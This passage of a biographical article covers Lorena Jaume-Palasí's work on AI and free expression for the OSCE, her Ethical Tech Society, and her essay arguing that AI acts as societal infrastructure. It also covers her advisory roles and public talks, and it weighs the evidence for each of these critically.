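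She points out that automated filters remove mockery and heated political argument but miss illegal posts that harm the people they target. One study of tweets found that systems for detecting abuse were biased against African-American English, so they could silence the groups they were supposed to protect. A system trained in one culture may also misjudge another. She cites YouTube's filters for terrorist content, which reportedly deleted more than 100,000 videos that the Syrian Archive was preserving as evidence of human rights abuses.

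The emphasis on context resembles the Dynamic Coalition on Publicness's view that there are many public arenas. If so, one filter cannot apply the same standard to all of them. The resemblance doesn't prove that she supplied the argument, since many free-speech lawyers would also make it.

Bukovska's claim that AI could not recognise figurative speech was fair for the filters of 2020, but language models now handle irony and context much better. The legal argument still holds, because even when a model interprets a joke correctly, there may be no agreed definition to apply to it. A company under pressure to delete quickly also has little reason to leave doubtful posts up.

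The paper's preliminary recommendations cover the whole project. Those most relevant to hate speech were:

- States should restrict speech only where evidence shows that this is strictly necessary, and should separate the fight against illegal speech from measures that discourage lawful speech.
- States should require platforms to assess the effects of their AI systems on human rights, paying particular attention to groups at risk of discrimination.
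- Platforms should publish regular figures on their use of AI to remove and rank content, with different levels of access for users, researchers and regulators.
- Researchers should study whether tools for finding illegal content work, and how to promote speech that counters hatred.

Bukovska also wanted the extra automation companies had introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic to remain temporary. The recommendations are sensible, but large platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, and the paper leaves open the hardest practical question, which is how many mistakes would be acceptable and which kind is worse.

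About 200 people attended an online event on the paper on 8 July. OSCE (2020) named nine speakers, not including Jaume-Palasí. A public consultation followed, with more expert meetings planned for the autumn. In the first half of 2021, the OSCE and the digital rights organisation Access Now held four further workshops. These led to a longer policy manual, *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and freedom of expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2022). Several of its fourteen recommendations went further than the 2020 paper, including calls for human review, independent appeals and the right to opt out of all automated decision-making. The OSCE's *Policy Manual* page credits well over a hundred authors and contributors but not her, so her documented work for the project belongs to its first phase.

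### The European Parliament

Burg Hülshoff also describes her as an adviser to the European Parliament, but does not name a committee, date or subject. She may have given evidence at a hearing, in which case the Parliament's archives would normally hold a programme or recording. She may instead have advised a political group or a single member informally, which might have left no public record.

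## The Ethical Tech Society, later writing and present work, from 2018

After AlgorithmWatch, Jaume-Palasí set up The Ethical Tech Society, probably between mid-2018 and May 2019, when she appeared at re:publica as its founder. IDEES wrote in February 2020 that she "cofounded" AlgorithmWatch and, "shortly after", the Society. This could mean that she had a co-founder, but every other host calls her the founder, and none names a co-founder.

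re:publica describes the Society as *gemeinnützig*. This is a charitable status that German tax offices grant to associations, companies and foundations alike, so it doesn't settle the legal form. Cyber Valley, a research partnership on AI around Stuttgart and Tübingen, lists her as its CEO. The title fits a company better than an association, though people use English job titles loosely.

The Society's purpose is to research automation and digitisation and to assess, by ethical standards, what they mean for society. A watchdog starts by investigating what a particular system does, as AlgorithmWatch did with Google's search results in 2017. The Society's stated task puts more emphasis on deciding which standard to judge such findings by, although AlgorithmWatch also wanted to explain systems and propose remedies. This emphasis suits Jaume-Palasí, who had supplied theory at AlgorithmWatch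 while others tested the software.

It is unclear what the Society has produced. NEXT, a digital conference in Hamburg, calls it "fact- and theory-based", but none of the conferences and institutions that hosted Jaume-Palasí mentions a study, a project or a member of staff. Speaker biographies seldom list reports, so the Society may have done more than they suggest. On the available evidence, it looks mainly like a base for her own speaking and writing. AlgorithmWatch had much more documented work within two years of its launch.

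The German broadcaster DW probably misdescribed the society's aims in *Do ethics and algorithms go together?* (2019), a two-minute video that introduced her as campaigning for IT specialists to program ethical standards into algorithms. She and Spielkamp had argued nearly the opposite in the 2017 working paper, that ethics concerns people who act and that regulating programs misses this. She may have changed her mind, but more likely an editor condensed a complicated view into one line. She could ask programmers to take responsibility for the value judgements they make without contradicting the paper, because that demand is on people rather than their code.

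### AI as infrastructure

Her main academic publication of these years is Jaume-Palasi (2019), *Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence*, a 22-page article in the New York quarterly *Social Research*. She returned to the subject in an essay for IDEES, a journal of the Catalan government's think tank, when the journal was preparing a special issue on AI. The essay appeared in Spanish and Catalan (as *Les societats en l'era de l'automatització*), probably in early 2020.

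In *Las sociedades en la era de la automatización*, Jaume-Palasí begins by defining AI as a technology people use to plan the future. She writes that planning involves making things intelligible, calculable and systematic. For example, a city that wants software to plan its bus routes must first turn people's journeys into trips it can count and fit into a model. The data may leave out walks people take because there is no bus.

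She then turns to the history of the idea of the future, which she argues is closely tied to monotheism in Western cultures. In monotheism, she says, the story of societies runs in a line towards a foretold end of the world, when people go to paradise or hell. She sees this as a radical break with classical cultures, which in her account had no notion of the past or of prehistory, only a story of a divine origin that resembled the present.

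The contrast is too sharp. The Greek poet Hesiod described a series of earlier human races, and Thucydides opened his history by working out how poor and unsettled early Greece had been. Roman engineers planned aqueducts without a monotheistic view of history.

The broader idea has more respectable precedents. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular version of the Christian hope for salvation. Hans Blumenberg objected that Christians expected God to end history from outside, while believers in progress expect people to improve the world from within history. His objection is also a problem for Jaume-Palasí. An official who forecasts next winter's hospital admissions is extrapolating from earlier winters, and it is not obvious how this derives from the Christian idea of a Last Judgement.

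Her definition of AI is also dated. It fits software that forecasts crime or scores borrowers, the kind she had studied at AlgorithmWatch, much better than it fits a chatbot that drafts a letter.

Fortunately, her central claim needs neither the theology nor the definition. The editors of the issue, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda, in *AI*, summarised it in their introduction. Set out as steps, it goes roughly like this:

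1. Anyone who automates a process with AI builds an invisible layer of software into it, and this layer permanently mediates the dealings of everyone involved.
2. Such a layer is infrastructure, although it is immaterial.
3. AI therefore brings infrastructure into sectors where an infrastructural dimension was previously unthinkable.
4. Infrastructure is the "architectonic expression" of a society's politics, meaning that political choices take a lasting form in what a society builds.
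5. AI therefore affects societies at the collective level and not the individual one, so introducing it requires thinking about society as a whole.

Jaume-Palasí criticises the habit of judging AI by its effects on one person at a time. If a city uses software to assign children to schools, for example, a parent can appeal against one child's place, but no such appeal addresses how the software influences which schools fill up and which neighbourhoods mix. She had made a similar point in 2017 about predictive policing, where the harm fell on a whole district. By 2020 she was applying it to AI in general.

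This is a more useful way to think about AI than a list of ethical principles for individual products, because it draws attention to decisions that are hard to reverse. A hospital that has rebuilt its appointments around a piece of software, for example, would have to reorganise to remove it. The argument doesn't depend on the software being clever, because even a crude scoring program can become infrastructure. It therefore holds even though López de Mántaras and his co-editors' judgement that artificial general intelligence was "really, really, far away" has aged badly.

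The first three steps still claim too much. Some uses of AI are easy to abandon. A doctor who tries a diagnostic tool for a month and drops it has built nothing permanent. Immaterial infrastructure is also not new. Postcodes, accounting standards and filing systems governed how people dealt with institutions long before anyone automated them. Jaume-Palasí could reply that a clerk can bend a filing rule, while software applies the same rule to everyone and its owner can change it overnight. That difference is real, but it is mostly about how quickly rules can change and how widely they apply.

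The fourth step leaves open whose politics the infrastructure reflects. When a Spanish town buys software from an American company, it gets design choices made for other customers in another country. Buying the software is a political decision, but the town did not make most of the choices built into it. The software may therefore reflect the supplier's priorities more than the society's, which if anything strengthens the case for public scrutiny.

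The last step of her argument is the weakest. A dam changes a whole valley, but it also floods one family's house, and that family has its own complaint. People wrongly refused a loan likewise need an individual remedy, whatever the lending system does to the economy. The claim would be easier to defend if it said "collective as well as individual", and it would still support her conclusion that society has to think about these systems before adopting them.

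In the same issue, Joana Barbany described the Catalan Charter for Digital Rights and Responsibilities, which requires algorithmic transparency and defends individual freedoms. According to López de Mántaras and colleagues, the charter came out of citizen participation, and the Catalan parliament approved it. The charter shows how the two levels can fit together, because people thinking collectively about technology decided that they wanted individual rights.

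The sociologist César Rendueles asked which social changes had led people to expect so much of AI, rather than how AI will change society. He saw a bubble, particularly around systems based on big data. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a town can rebuild its services around a technology it overrates and end up with the infrastructure but not the benefits.

The editors called Jaume-Palasí's argument "a very interesting point of view indeed" and did not challenge it. Their summary does not specify who should do the societal thinking. A parliament, a regulator and a citizens' assembly would probably reach different answers about the same system, so an official deciding whether to buy it needs to know whose answer to follow.

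### Advisory boards and the Cotec list

She had a chance to apply these ideas at Cyber Valley, which brings together universities, Max Planck institutes and companies. Its Public Advisory Board is an independent committee that considers the ethical and social implications of proposed research projects. The board first met in Tübingen in September 2019 and presented a roadmap. By mid-November it had elected Professor Regina Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson, and at its third meeting, on 5 March 2020, it chose a deputy. In December 2020 it published a mission statement defining its core task and the contexts and consequences of its work.

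Cyber Valley links Jaume-Palasí's profile to news of all these events, so she probably sat on the board from the beginning until at least December 2020. It is unclear when she left. The profile also lists her as a member of the EU's expert group on AI, but this was already out of date when the board first met.

A board of this kind can raise objections before anyone has built the system, when changes are easiest to make. But if Jaume-Palasí is right about infrastructure, a board that reviews projects one at a time may accept ten that add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole.

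She sat on the advisory board for education and discourse at the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad. She was a member by May 2019, when re:publica listed the position in her biography, but the dates her term began and ended are not known.

In 2018 the Cotec Foundation, a Spanish body that promotes innovation, chose her as one of its 100 experts. According to RightsCon, the group consisted of experts for social change and innovation, and the foundation chose her for her work on automation and ethics. She was probably still at AlgorithmWatch at the time, so the choice reflects her work there more than her work at the Society. It was probably just an honour, since there is no sign that it came with duties.

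### Theatres and festivals

Cultural institutions also invited her, but the surviving records are mostly biographies without programmes. The Maxim Gorki Theater in Berlin has a page on her that names no production. Such theatres regularly host debates, and she most likely took part in one. According to the Gorki, she has written on data protection, public goods, discrimination, and "privacy and publicity". "Publicity" is almost certainly a translation of *Öffentlichkeit*, which she calls "publicness" in English. The theatre's page also mentions that she testified several times before the European Parliament and the European Commission on AI and ethics. Burg Hülshoff most likely describes her as an adviser to the Parliament because of such hearings.

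Burg Hülshoff lists her as an "Artist", probably because its website uses that label for its guests. Its biography of her, which dates from 2020 or later, gives the best indication of where her research was heading. Her interests there are the public interest, practices of power, and "cultures of recognition" in technological contexts. The first two follow from the infrastructure essay, while recognition seems to be newer. Philosophers use the word for people acknowledging one another as persons with equal standing, but in a technological context she may also have had face recognition in mind.

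The best-documented of these appearances is her keynote at Ars Electronica, a festival of art, technology and society based in Linz, Austria. She spoke on the festival's online channel, in English, for 45 minutes on the evening of 10 September 2020. The announcement, Ars Electronica's *Key Note* (2020), gives no title for the talk.

### Present work

That keynote is her last public appearance with a firm date. The only later trace is Cyber Valley's news of December 2020, which is relevant only if, as inferred, she was still on the board. No post, talk or publication from 2025 or 2026 can be confirmed. She and the Society may still be working, since small organisations and freelance advisers often leave few public documents.

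The NEXT speaker page, still online in April 2026, names her as the Society's founder and executive director. It is poor evidence of her current role, because conferences keep old speaker pages for years and this one gives no year for the event. It calls her a former member of the EU group, so it dates from after October 2018. It doesn't mention her reported appointment to Spain's AI Advisory Council in 2020, but this is only weak evidence that the page is older than the appointment, because Ars Electronica also left it out two months after the minister created the council.
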